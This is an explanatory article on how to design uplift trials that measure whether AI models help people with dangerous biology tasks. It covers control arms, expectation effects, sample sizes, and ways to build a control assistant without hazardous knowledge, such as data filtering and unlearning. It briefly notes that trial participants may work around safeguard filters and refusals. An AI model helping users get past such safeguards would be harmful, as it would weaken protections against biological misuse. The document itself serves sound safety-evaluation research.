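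The first-attempt gap could be due to chance, even though it looks large. If the AI made no difference, at least three of the four successes would still fall in the AI arm about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, sometimes by suggesting how to word a prompt, so neither arm relied only on its assigned tools. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing tasks that hardly anyone in the control arm can complete. They also argue that small trials should focus on recording where and how AI changes what people do, because people vary too much for a simple test of statistical significance to be useful.

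### Larger effects on computer-based tasks

AI helped far more when people only had to produce answers or code. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, researchers from Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio tested novices on eight sets of biology problems. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest. In the control condition, they used the internet without AI, searching with Google's "Web" tab to avoid AI summaries. In the AI condition, they could consult several models and compare the answers.

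After statistical adjustment, AI raised accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The study's headline figure of 4.16 (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, whereas accuracy rose roughly 3.4-fold. On a test of practical virology knowledge, novices scored 5.1 percent without AI and 27.7 percent with it. Experts who used the internet but no AI scored 22.2 percent.

The exception was a long virology design task, on which the control group scored 58.2 percent and the AI group 53.4 percent. The researchers had given both groups the scientific paper that described the central method, so the AI could not help by finding it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes the scores harder to interpret. Still, the result is what one would expect when the control group gets better resources.

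Expectation could have affected these results. The researchers randomly assigned the people who did the coding tasks, but the ten who did the written tasks alternated between having AI and not having it. Comparing each person with themselves removes differences in ability. However, someone who had AI on the previous problem knows what they are missing on the next one and may not try as hard. Most of these participants were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers. The researchers acknowledged that expectation might bias their estimate, and said they had not blinded participants because no placebo for an AI assistant exists.

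### How AI companies define the control

AI companies also run uplift trials before releasing models, often with small groups of trained biologists. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a report on the model's abilities and risks) describes a trial in which PhD-level biologists had 16 hours to write a complete plan for a difficult, published virology procedure. Six had only the internet, ten had the older model Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview without its usual safeguards.

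Graders checked each plan for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure. Plans by Mythos Preview users averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6 users. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview users did significantly better than the internet-only group. But it had decided that an average below 1.8 would be notable, and 4.3 is well above that.

The older model, Opus 4.6, also provides general assistance, so comparing the newer model with it removes some of the effect of that assistance from the estimate. But Opus 4.6 also has some hazardous capability, so the comparison shows only how much the newer model adds, which could include better general assistance. Comparisons between separate trials are less reliable. In an earlier trial, people with the still older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group, but they had four days instead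 of three.

Anthropic ran a second trial in which ten biologists, all with access to Mythos Preview, tried to design a catastrophic biological scenario. Outside experts judged how much the model had contributed and whether each plan would work, and found the results similar to those for earlier models. Because the trial had no internet-only arm, its measure of uplift was the experts' opinion of how much the model had helped.

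Other 2026 statements about uplift also draw on expert judgment. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as having High capability in biological and chemical risk. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the nonprofit's own biologists found that the strongest of the three gave "meaningful expert uplift" on dual-use tasks, which have both beneficial and harmful applications. Experts can often tell whether an answer would have been hard to find, but a control arm is needed to learn whether people would have found it anyway.

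Companies must also decide which version of a model to test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations of one model. Fable 5.1 is the version for general use and has additional biology safeguards. A strictly pragmatic trial of the public release would use Fable 5.1. Testing a version without safeguards makes sense if attackers might get around them, and nearly 90 percent of the AI users in *LLM Novice Uplift* gave no sign that safeguards had caused them difficulty.

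### What belongs in the internet-only arm

It is hard to keep AI out of an internet-only arm. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological capabilities, interviewed people who had run uplift trials. Some researchers try to restrict the control arm to what was online in 2023, before AI had spread through the web. But that version of the web no longer exists, because search engines now show AI summaries and many pages contain AI-written text.

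People in the control arm can also use a chatbot at home, which is much easier than obtaining an experimental drug. Suppose AI raises success from 20 to 30 percent, and one in five people in the control arm secretly uses it and benefits just as much. The control arm's success rate rises to 22 percent, and the measured effect falls from 10 points to 8. In Active Site's trial, four of the 76 internet-only participants admitted to occasional AI use, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions. Because participants may not admit all their AI use, practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested lending them restricted laptops, monitoring AI use, and offering an amnesty at the end of the study so that people can report breaking the rules without losing pay or being penalized in other ways.

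The internet without AI may no longer be the right comparison. An attacker who cannot get a new model may already have an older one, such as a model that anyone can download. If uplift means capabilities that an attacker could not find anywhere else, the control arm should arguably have the best of these older models. Both arms would then have the general assistance that older models provide, so the estimated uplift would usually be smaller.

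However, comparing each new model only with the one before it can hide a large change. If each of five successive models adds 4 percentage points to the success rate, each comparison shows a small increase, but the total is 20 points. An internet-only arm with fixed resources would show the total change, and an older-model arm would show what the latest release adds. A trial with both, like Anthropic's virology trial, can measure both if each arm is large enough.

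The practitioners did not agree on a single best control. They favored having researchers state which existing tools the AI would replace, and thought standard sets of control resources for common settings would make studies easier to compare. McCaslin and colleagues also recommend that researchers report how they kept AI out of the control arm and any notable failures to do so.

### Expectation as part of realistic use

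The interviews don't settle whether expectation is a confound (an outside influence that distorts the estimate) or part of how people really use AI. Paskov and colleagues present this as a choice about interpretation. Researchers who want to say what a model can do, or to compare models across studies, should try to remove the effect of expectation. Those who want to know what happens when people get the model can reasonably leave it in.

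The second option works only if volunteers have roughly the same expectations as attackers. In Schwartz and Lellouch's pragmatic trial, researchers choose patients from the group that will later receive the treatment. Researchers cannot recruit terrorists, so they use students, professionals or their own colleagues, whose motives differ. A student on an hourly wage may lose faith in an assistant after two bad answers and stop asking, whereas a determined attacker might keep trying for months. Paying volunteers for results, as McCaslin and colleagues recommend, can bring their effort closer to an attacker's, but it also gives the control arm a reason to cheat. Expectations also change over time. In Active Site's trial, AI users thought the AI was less useful by the end than they had near the start.

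The realism argument is even weaker for rivalry and demoralization in the control arm. Attackers who have only the internet were not randomly denied AI, so they need not react in either way. A pragmatic design justifies counting the effects of AI users' expectations, but not these reactions, which the trial itself creates.

This matters more when the measured effect is small. A 5-point error would not change the conclusion for the coding task in *LLM Novice Uplift*, where people scored 16.7 percent without AI and 77.8 percent with it. But it could account for more than a third of the 13.5-point difference that Hong and colleagues observed in growing cells.

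### Where the effect comes from

The main criticism of the internet-only comparison is that it measures a model's total effect without identifying the source. Two models might each raise success on a task by 12 points. With the first, 10 points come from hazardous capability and 2 from general assistance and expectation, while with the second the figures are reversed. An internet-only trial would give the same result for both, but removing the hazardous capability would eliminate most of the first model's uplift and hardly any of the second's. Keeping the second model off the market might also achieve little if attackers could get the same general assistance from other models.

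Supporters of the internet-only comparison can reply that the company does not release the parts of a model separately. If the total effect is dangerously large, the company should first hold back or restrict the model, then find out why it is dangerous. It can also test a planned safeguard without dividing the effect into parts, by giving one arm the model with the safeguard, another the model without it and a third only the internet. The results show how much uplift remains, including any that participants gain by getting around the safeguard.

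Researchers can also look for the source of an improvement in records of what people did, but those records can be hard to interpret. In *LLM Novice Uplift*, explanations of concepts received 35 percent of ratings for the most useful kind of help, finding information received 25 percent, and detecting errors received only 12 percent, which suggests that general assistance mattered a lot. But in the written responses, corrections of major errors were much more common with AI, while independent explanation and research did not change significantly. The researchers concluded that error correction might explain more of the improvement than the help people said they valued. Correcting an error can take either specialist knowledge or ordinary careful reading, so even this finding does not separate the hazardous capability from general assistance.

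The reply is most convincing for a decision about one model that people will soon use much as the volunteers did. Companies and governments often want to apply a result to the next model or to users with more practice, and for that they need to know what produced the effect. If most of it came from general assistance, a new model with the same biological knowledge but better planning could give much more uplift. An effect that came mostly from excitement about a new tool might fade as people got used to AI.

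## The case for a control assistant without the hazardous capability

A safeguard usually removes only part of the help an AI model gives. If a filter blocks questions about growing dangerous viruses, people can still ask the model to draw up a schedule, summarize a paper or explain why a workspace must be sterile. A company that has measured only the model's total uplift doesn't know how much would remain with the filter in place.

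A trial could separate the uplift that comes from the hazardous capability from the effect of everything else about having an AI by adding a control assistant, which would offer the same interaction as the full assistant but lack that capability. The difference between people's results with the full assistant and with the control assistant would be the specific effect. The difference between the control assistant and the internet-only arm would be the non-specific effect.

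### What a safeguard removes

Anthropic's June 2026 release shows how selective a safeguard can be. According to its system card, *Claude Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, and their 5.1 successors differ in the same way. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about biology or cybersecurity in one of Anthropic's apps, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 on tests that don't trigger the classifiers, and about as well as Opus 4.8 on tests that do. Its users therefore have a very capable assistant without the newest model's help with advanced biology.

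These are the model's own test scores, so they don't show how much less a person would achieve with Fable 5 than with Mythos 5. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) has the same limit. It uses "uplift" to mean changes in the benchmark results of biology assistants under different safeguards, and notes that claims about human capability need other evidence. A trial with a control assistant could provide that evidence.

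Companies already separate general from hazardous help when interpreting their safety policies. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic conceded that many models already give attackers "significant help" if that means any increase in productivity. It added that this reading did not match the risks its policy addressed and that it would probably revise the wording. The experts who tested Mythos Preview mostly valued its speed and breadth in tasks such as summarizing the literature and brainstorming, and their median rating was that it saved an expert meaningful time. If a company's threshold excludes general productivity gains, the total effect, which includes them, is the wrong number to compare with that threshold.

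*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reads uplift trials in the usual way, treating the difference between people with and without a model as evidence of the model's contribution to real-world risk. Supporters of a control assistant can accept that the model caused the difference and still object that the result doesn't show how to respond. If most of the uplift is non-specific, meaning that an assistant without the hazardous capability would also provide it, barriers outside the model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, would deserve more effort than filters.

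If a company tests a planned safeguard directly and finds that it barely reduces uplift, the company won't know why. Participants may have found ways around the filter, in which case a better one would help. But the hazardous capability may never have mattered much, and then improving the filter would waste money. Participants can't get hazardous knowledge out of a control assistant that doesn't have it, so its results show the most that any safeguard of this kind could achieve, before anyone builds one.

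*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study in which 527 people with limited training wrote hypothetical plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. An unreleased model improved only the radiological plans enough to exceed Amazon's threshold. Amazon then added training data aimed at the problem and updated its content filters, and follow-up results no longer exceeded the threshold. Amazon did not need a control assistant to decide on these changes and check them, because the total effect and a retest were enough. However, the highest-priority recommendation after the first round was to investigate why and where the model had helped with the radiological plans. A control assistant would have answered part of that question during the trial.

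### Splitting the total effect

The table below shows a trial with three arms. The success rates are invented.

| Arm | Expects help from AI | General assistance | Hazardous capability | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet-only | No | No | No | 10% |
| Control assistant | Yes | Yes | No | 16% |
| Full assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes | 25% |

The total effect is the sum of the other two:

total effect = non-specific effect + specific effect

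(25 − 10) = (16 − 10) + (25 − 16)

15 points = 6 points + 9 points

The equation holds whatever the rates are, because the control assistant's 16 percent cancels out. But the meaning of the two parts depends on how well researchers have built the control assistant. Suppose that removing the hazardous knowledge also made the assistant worse at planning, and its users succeeded only 13 percent of the time. The specific effect would then appear to be 12 points, but 3 of those would come from lost general assistance. If some hazardous knowledge remained and the rate was 19 percent, the specific effect would appear to be only 6 points.

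With the original numbers, a perfect safeguard would reduce the success rate from 25 to 16 percent, still above the 10 percent for people using only the internet. Six of the 15 points of uplift, or 40 percent, would remain. If a regulator allowed no more than 5 points of uplift over the internet, even a perfect filter on hazardous knowledge could not make this model acceptable.

The 9 points are what the hazardous capability adds for people who already have general assistance. The same knowledge might add less for someone with no help in turning it into a plan. The 9-point difference is the right quantity for decisions about safeguards, because people who use a safeguarded model still get its general assistance. But it doesn't measure how much hazardous knowledge the model contains. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, models working alone often did better than the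 novices using them, so the novices were not getting everything the models could offer. A specific effect near zero could mean that the knowledge is useless in practice, or that the participants didn't know what to ask.

The relative size of the two parts also depends on whether they are measured in percentage points or as ratios. In percentage points, the specific effect is 1.5 times the non-specific effect. As ratios, the two are about equal, because the control assistant multiplies the chance of success with the internet alone by 1.6, and the hazardous capability multiplies it again by 1.56. Percentage points are better for estimating how many more attackers would succeed. Either way, researchers should choose the scale before they see the results.

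### What the non-specific effect contains

The 6 points combine an expectancy effect, general assistance, and any rivalry or demoralization in the internet-only arm. The specific effect doesn't include that rivalry or demoralization, because it compares two groups that both have an assistant.

General assistance directly helps people do the task, so it is a second active ingredient rather than a side effect like dry mouth. A closer medical comparison is a trial that compares a two-drug pill with one of the drugs alone. That trial would show what the other drug adds, but doctors would not call the drug given to the control group a placebo.

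To separate the effect of expectation from that of general assistance, a trial would need a fourth arm with only one of the two. Researchers could try to make people expect help without giving them any, using an assistant that seems competent but contributes nothing. However, people would soon lose faith in an assistant that could not plan a week, and one that misled them would directly lower their results. Researchers could instead give people the ordinary control assistant but tell them beforehand that it is unlikely to be of much use.

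Suppose people in this fourth arm succeeded 14 percent of the time. Expectation would then account for 2 of the 6 points and general assistance for the other 4. This assumes that the warning removed all expectation and changed nothing else. But people who expect little from an assistant will probably ask it fewer questions, so they will also get less general assistance. A trial would also need about 5,000 people per arm to reliably detect a difference between 14 and 16 percent.

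A company choosing a filter may not need this further split, because filtering out hazardous knowledge leaves both parts in place. The split matters more for predicting how uplift will change with newer models and more experienced users.

### The cost in participants

Researchers commonly plan a trial to have 80 percent power and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each arm is approximately:

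n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5 percent false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. The part in square brackets reflects how much individual results vary by chance. Because of the last part, halving the difference between the arms roughly quadruples the number of people needed. For the full assistant against the control assistant, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.1875 + 0.1344) ÷ 0.0081, or about 312.

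| Comparison | Success rates | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 25% vs. 10% | 97 |
| Specific effect | 25% vs. 16% | 312 |
| Non-specific effect | 16% vs. 10% | 489 |

An ordinary two-arm trial of the total effect would therefore need 194 people. Detecting the specific effect as well would take 312 people with each assistant and 97 with only the internet, or 721 in total. A trial that could reliably detect all three effects would need about 1,290. Active Site's trial, with 153 participants, had low power even for the total effect.

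*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets the false-alarm rate for new causal claims at 0.5 percent instead of 5 percent, which would increase the 312 participants to about 530. It also warns that testing whether an effect differs between groups takes roughly four times as many people as testing the effect itself. Researchers would therefore need an even larger trial to learn whether the hazardous capability helps trained biologists more than novices.

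Someone who cares mainly about the total effect could reasonably object that the third arm takes people away from the two arms that measure it. If researchers divided the same 721 people between the full assistant and the internet, the 95 percent margin of error for the total effect would be about 5.4 points, compared with about 7.7 points in the three-arm trial. Whether the third arm is worth that loss of precision depends on whether anyone will use the specific effect to make a decision.

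### Graded and step-by-step outcomes

The numbers are this large partly because a pass-or-fail outcome throws information away. Someone who fails at the last step counts the same as someone who never started. With a graded score, the number of people needed in each arm is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Suppose scores in each arm follow a bell curve with the same spread, and everyone above a fixed mark passes. Pass rates of 16 and 25 percent then correspond to a difference between the arms of 0.32 standard deviations (d = 0.32). Detecting this difference by comparing scores rather than pass rates takes about 153 people per arm instead of 312. For the non-specific effect, the number falls from 489 to about 190. A trial of all three effects would need roughly 535 people instead of 1,290.

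Existing trials show that graded outcomes can detect large effects in small groups. Anthropic's virology trial counted the failures in each plan and found a significant difference between 12 people with Mythos Preview and six with only the internet. Gupta and colleagues had experts score each stage of a plan for accuracy, completeness and chance of success. In each domain, they compared 35 to 49 people who had the model from the start with 85 to 92 who did not. Groups of that size can reliably detect a difference of about half a standard deviation, or a somewhat larger one after Gupta and colleagues' correction for testing many measures. Such groups would be large enough to detect the total effect of 0.61 standard deviations in the invented example, but not the specific effect.

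Scoring individual steps may also show where the hazardous capability helps. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends separate measures of finding information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, physical work and recovering from failure. Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues favored measuring subtasks, because an overall score for a long task can hide improvement in its parts. These measures would help check whether the control assistant lacks only the hazardous capability. Users of the full assistant should do better mainly at steps that take specialist knowledge. If they were also much better at keeping to a schedule, the two assistants probably differed in other ways.

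Graded scores can mislead when one mistake ruins the whole task. A plan with nine correct steps out of ten may fail as completely as a plan with three. Gupta and colleagues told their experts to rate each step as though the earlier ones had succeeded, so a plan could score well on later steps that no one could have reached. They therefore also asked the experts how likely the whole plan was to work. A trial with a control assistant would need a similar overall measure, even if the trial had less statistical power to detect a difference on it.

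### What the 2026 guidelines recommend

*Principles and Guidelines* says researchers should make the interface identical in both arms except for the AI's assistance. The two versions should demand the same amount of thinking, be equally complicated to use and give access to the same information, and researchers should pilot both to check. The AI arm should have no other advantages, such as extra training or a better layout. A control assistant would be much closer to the experience of using the full assistant than a window with its AI features disabled, because people in both arms would ask questions and read answers.

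Under the guidelines, researchers should report who was blinded in each role and disclose when participants could not be blinded because the presence of AI was obvious. If both arms have an assistant, its presence no longer reveals which arm someone is in, although the quality of its answers still might.

*Principles and Guidelines* mentions a "placebo interface" only in a list of four possible controls and does not explain what it should do. The one related example, the disabled window, contains no working AI. A control assistant fits more naturally under another of the four, an "alternative tool". The guidelines therefore allow a control assistant but do not explain how to design one.

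The guidelines are more specific about effort. They recommend recording active and idle time, the number of questions people ask the AI, and how often they revise their work, because having an AI may increase motivation. In a trial with two assistants, these records would help show whether both groups worked equally hard. Equal effort would suggest that the groups had similar expectations, though people can also work harder because an assistant's answers are good. The guidelines are a carefully reasoned checklist, but they have not yet been piloted or systematically reviewed by other researchers, and there is no direct evidence that following them improves trials.

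### The nearest precedents

No published uplift trial appears to have used an assistant without hazardous knowledge as its control. Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier studies of people using AI on tasks related to these weapons, and none seems to have had such an arm. The usual design is that of Anthropic's trial, the only one listed in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven AI companies. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either basic internet resources alone or those resources plus a version of Claude without safeguards.

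According to Gupta and colleagues, the uplift in that trial was 2.53-fold with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model. If Sonnet 4 is treated as a rough control assistant, the uplift with Opus 4 is about 1.5 times the control's. But Sonnet 4 has hazardous knowledge of its own, which would make this ratio an underestimate of the hazardous capability's effect, while any advantage of Opus 4 in general assistance would make it an overestimate. The trial also had so few participants that the ratio could be far off by chance.

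In Gupta and colleagues' study, one group planned without the model for a day and then revised the plan with the model in a four-hour second session. No group had a second session without the model. The improvement on the second day therefore reflects both the model's help and four more hours of work. Comparison with a group that spent the same four hours revising its plans with a control assistant would have removed the effects of both the extra time and general assistance.

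The trial in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) comes closer in one respect, because everyone had an assistant. The company wanted to know whether Beam, which anyone can download, would help attackers more than existing downloadable models. Ten people without a scientific education used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. They had five hours and could use only their assigned model. Reflection AI gave the models aliases, so participants knew they had an AI but not which one.

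The average score was 6.6 with Kimi K3 and 0.4 with Beam. One person scored 56, about 85 percent of the Kimi K3 group's total points. Eight of the ten Kimi K3 users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero, so a graded score offered little advantage over pass or fail. The task was too hard for these participants for the trial to show a difference between the models.

Kimi K3 also had hazardous knowledge, scoring 50.5 percent on a test of practical virology knowledge, compared with 52 percent for Beam and 21.1 percent for human experts. Comparing two models with similar hazardous knowledge hides most of the effect that a control assistant without it would reveal. Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices. Participants' low scores partly support this, since a model cannot have added more points than its users earned. But with ten people per group, the true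 share of Kimi K3 users who would score above zero could be from about 3 to 56 percent.

An earlier trial by Anthropic, from 2024, may have come closest to the three-arm design. Gupta and colleagues list it as having 30 experts, three arms and two versions of Claude 3, one trained to avoid harmful answers and the other trained only to be helpful. The third arm presumably had no AI. If so, the safety-trained version served as the control assistant, since it could help with ordinary work but would refuse many dangerous requests. But it still had the hazardous knowledge, and participants could have worked out from its refusals which version they were using. The study found no significant uplift, but if the experts were evenly divided among the arms, it could reliably have detected only a very large difference, of about 1.25 standard deviations.

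## Ways to build the control assistant

A control assistant should feel the same to use as the full assistant and plan, summarize and explain just as well. It should also be inert, meaning it neither helps nor harms its users through the hazardous capability. Researchers have about seven ways to build one.

### A chat window with no AI

The easiest option to build is the disabled window that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends. It is inert and keeps any convenience of having notes and files in one place, but participants can tell it is a control the first time they use it. They also get no general assistance, so this is an internet-only arm with better software. It is still useful when the full assistant comes inside an elaborate workspace, because otherwise the measured effect of the AI would include the workspace's benefits.

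The control assistant could be a simple program, such as one that turns the user's statements into questions. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, worked this way, and researchers have since compared it with GPT-3 to study people's beliefs about AI. A participant trying to find out why their cells have died would recognize such a program as a placebo within a few messages.

### The same model with its safeguards on

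Researchers could keep a model's safeguards, such as its classifiers and its training to refuse, in the control assistant and remove them from the full assistant. Both arms would then use the same model, with the same writing style and planning skill. The two assistants would match until a participant asked for something the safeguards block. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the trial by Scale AI and SecureBio, concluded that users easily recognize a refusal as a safety measure and may then look for another route.

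A safeguarded model can also still help substantially, because it retains the relevant knowledge. The AI users in that trial used safeguarded models, yet 89.6 percent of them had little difficulty getting relevant information, and the AI users as a group were more than three times as accurate as people without AI. A control assistant that helped this much could hide most of the specific effect.

The 89.6 percent figure is less reliable than it looks. AI programs labeled what participants mentioned in their notes, so the figure includes everyone who did not write about difficulty with safeguards, even anyone who gave up without saying so. The same labels show that about a quarter of AI users mentioned a refusal at least once. But they also show refusals in the notes of 22 percent of people working without AI, so some of the labels are probably wrong.

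Safeguards also vary by model and task. When the researchers gave the trial's long virology design task to four models working alone, two refused most or all of it. Newer safeguards can be less obvious. Anthropic's Fable 5 passes certain requests to an older model instead of refusing them. This would make a better control than a refusal because the participant still gets an answer, but it would be only as inert as the older model.

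### An older or smaller model

An older or smaller model is a ready-made control, and researchers can hide its name, as Reflection AI did. But models with less hazardous knowledge usually also have less general ability.

Two sets of test questions show the size of the problem. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security, each with four options, so random guessing scores 25 percent. They cover knowledge that leads up to or resembles dangerous knowledge, because publishing questions about the dangerous knowledge itself would help attackers. Models scored about the same on the public questions as on 122 biology questions that Li and colleagues withheld as too sensitive, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable stand-in. The second test, MMLU, covers 57 subjects, from law to college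 biology.

Zephyr-7B, a small model that Li and colleagues tested, scored 65.5 percent on the WMDP biology questions, which measure hazardous knowledge, and 58.5 percent on MMLU, which measures general ability. The 2026 model Qwen3.5 scored 83.2 and 82.4 percent in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026). Replacing Qwen3.5 with Zephyr-7B would therefore lower the hazardous knowledge score by about 18 points and the general ability score by about 24, though the comparison is rough because the two teams ran their tests separately. Participants using the smaller model would probably notice its poor general help well before they noticed any gap in its knowledge of virology.

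### Training without the hazardous material

Developers can get a closer match by training two models in the same way but removing hazardous text from one model's training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with a two-stage filter. The first stage searched each document for keywords taken from papers on dual-use biology and kept documents with fewer than two of them, about 92 percent of the total. In the second stage, a small AI classifier checked the remaining documents and removed those it classified as hazardous. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the keywords had flagged.

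O'Brien and colleagues trained each model from scratch, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The unfiltered model scored about 50 percent on the WMDP biology questions. The filtered models also beat chance when they could compare the four options, but not when they had to rate each answer separately, which prevents some guessing tricks. The filtered models showed no overall loss on tests of common sense, reading and knowledge outside biology. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

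Deleting whole documents discards harmless text too, since an article about growing vegetables may mention a pathogen once. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) instead removed individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. Rathi and Radford could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they removed medical knowledge as a stand-in. Their largest filtered models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Scores in biology fell slightly, while scores in other sciences and the humanities did not change noticeably.

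The filtering was also more effective in larger models. An unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of the computing power of the largest token-filtered model to predict medical text equally well, and about 1/30 of that of a model trained with whole documents removed.

A filtered control assistant requires a second full training run, which would be extremely expensive for a leading model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid this by adding a small detachable module for each sensitive subject, such as virology. During training, text about virology always changes the virology module but only sometimes changes the rest of the model. Virology knowledge therefore collects in the module, and switching the module off leaves a model much like one trained on filtered text. This resemblance held for models from 50 million to 5 billion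 parameters.

This method is also less affected by mistakes in sorting the training text. When Roland and colleagues labeled only half of the text, the filtered models still learned the excluded subjects as well as an ordinary model does with 85 percent of its training. Models with the modules switched off learned them as well as an ordinary model does with 60 percent. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) similarly reserves part of the network for biology and sets it to zero after training. In a model trained on Wikipedia, this removed more knowledge of biology than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge. *DETER* (2026) instead interrupts training with regular updates that suppress the sensitive subject. It is mainly meant to make the knowledge harder to add later, which matters less in a trial because participants have only a chat window.

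A detachable module would suit an uplift trial well because both arms could use the same model on the same servers, with the module on for one arm and off for the other. But Roland and colleagues have not tested the method in larger models or after the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. O'Brien and colleagues also left out most of that training, because their tests needed only answers to single questions. So for the assistants in recent uplift trials, only the companies that trained them could realistically build this kind of control.

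### Removing the knowledge after training

Unlearning starts with a finished model and changes it so that it no longer has certain knowledge. Li and colleagues introduced a method called CUT alongside their benchmark. As a model reads text, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent what it has read. CUT first compares the activations for "You are a novice at bioterrorism" with those for the same sentence with "an expert" in place of "a novice". The difference gives a direction that stands for lacking the knowledge. Further training then makes the following quantity as small as possible:

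‖new(hazardous text) − [old(hazardous text) + c × novice direction]‖² + α × ‖new(ordinary text) − old(ordinary text)‖²

Here, "old" and "new" are the activations of the original and changed models. The first part pushes the new model's activations on hazardous text toward the novice's, and c sets how strong that push is. The second part keeps the new model's activations on ordinary text, which came from Wikipedia, close to the original model's, and α sets how much weight this part gets.

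Jin and colleagues' method, REX, combines unlearning with removable parts. It works on models that contain hundreds of small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. REX copies the experts that hazardous text activates unusually often and adds the copies to the model. Further training on hazardous text changes only the added experts, and further training on ordinary text changes only the original ones. Deleting the added experts then removes much of the hazardous knowledge, and a light round of unlearning reduces what is left.

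The table shows percentage scores before and after removal. Jin and colleagues ran RMU, a later version of Li and colleagues' method, for comparison.

| Model | Method | WMDP biology, before | WMDP biology, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | CUT | 65.5 | 29.3 | 58.5 | 57.0 |
| Yi-34B | CUT | 76.3 | 30.9 | 72.9 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | RMU | 83.2 | 44.1 | 82.4 | 82.4 |
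| Qwen3.5 | REX | 83.2 | 32.4 | 82.4 | 77.2 |
| Gemma 4 | RMU | 78.9 | 29.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 |
| Gemma 4 | REX | 78.9 | 33.6 | 74.3 | 68.7 |

These methods work much better than switching to a smaller model, since each removed at least 35 points of hazardous knowledge while lowering general ability by about 6 points or less. But in Jin and colleagues' tests, biology and health subjects made up 15 percent of MMLU's questions and accounted for 57 to 75 percent of REX's losses, which works out to a fall of roughly 20 points in those subjects. CUT also removed introductory virology along with hazardous virology. In a biology trial, textbook biology is part of general assistance, so a control assistant with this gap would make the specific effect look too large.

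REX's big advantage for a trial is that it produces a matched pair of models. The model with its added experts scored 80.8 percent on the WMDP biology questions and 80.1 percent on MMLU, and deleting those experts lowered the scores to 32.4 and 77.2 percent. All the other parameters were identical, so the two versions should sound much alike. To check whether deleting any experts would have the same effect, Jin and colleagues deleted the same number of original experts at random from a different model, and its WMDP score hardly changed.

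Researchers should measure the finished assistant, because scores on hazardous knowledge can change in the last stages of training. After Qwen3.5 was trained to follow instructions, the version without the added experts scored 42.8 percent on the WMDP biology questions, compared with 81.7 percent for the full version. The 39-point gap is still large, but the control assistant may no longer be inert.

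### Gaps in the control assistant's knowledge

A participant who asks about the missing subject will still get a reply, but it may be nonsense. Rathi and Radford asked their filtered models ordinary health questions and had another AI grade the answers. The answers were three to four times less coherent than an unfiltered model's and at least ten times less likely to be correct. One described bone cysts as a type of bacteria and then kept repeating the word "bacteria". Another warned, in fluent English, that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer. The first reply would immediately reveal the control assistant, while the second might go unnoticed but would mislead the user, so the assistant would not be inert.

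Researchers could train the control assistant to answer like a human generalist, who would explain the basics and admit to not knowing the rest. Rathi and Radford's results suggest that this is possible. After further training, models that had learned from token-filtered text refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary ones. These models could recognize medical questions even though they had learned little about medicine. If the control assistant constantly admitted ignorance, participants could identify it as easily as if it refused, so the full assistant would need to express doubt at a similar rate, perhaps on questions where its own answers are unreliable.

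A filtered model can still use hazardous information that it is given. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one when each question came with a passage containing the answer. A control assistant that can search the web may therefore find and use the knowledge that researchers removed. Turning off search in both assistants would prevent this, but the full assistant would then be weaker than the one people actually use.

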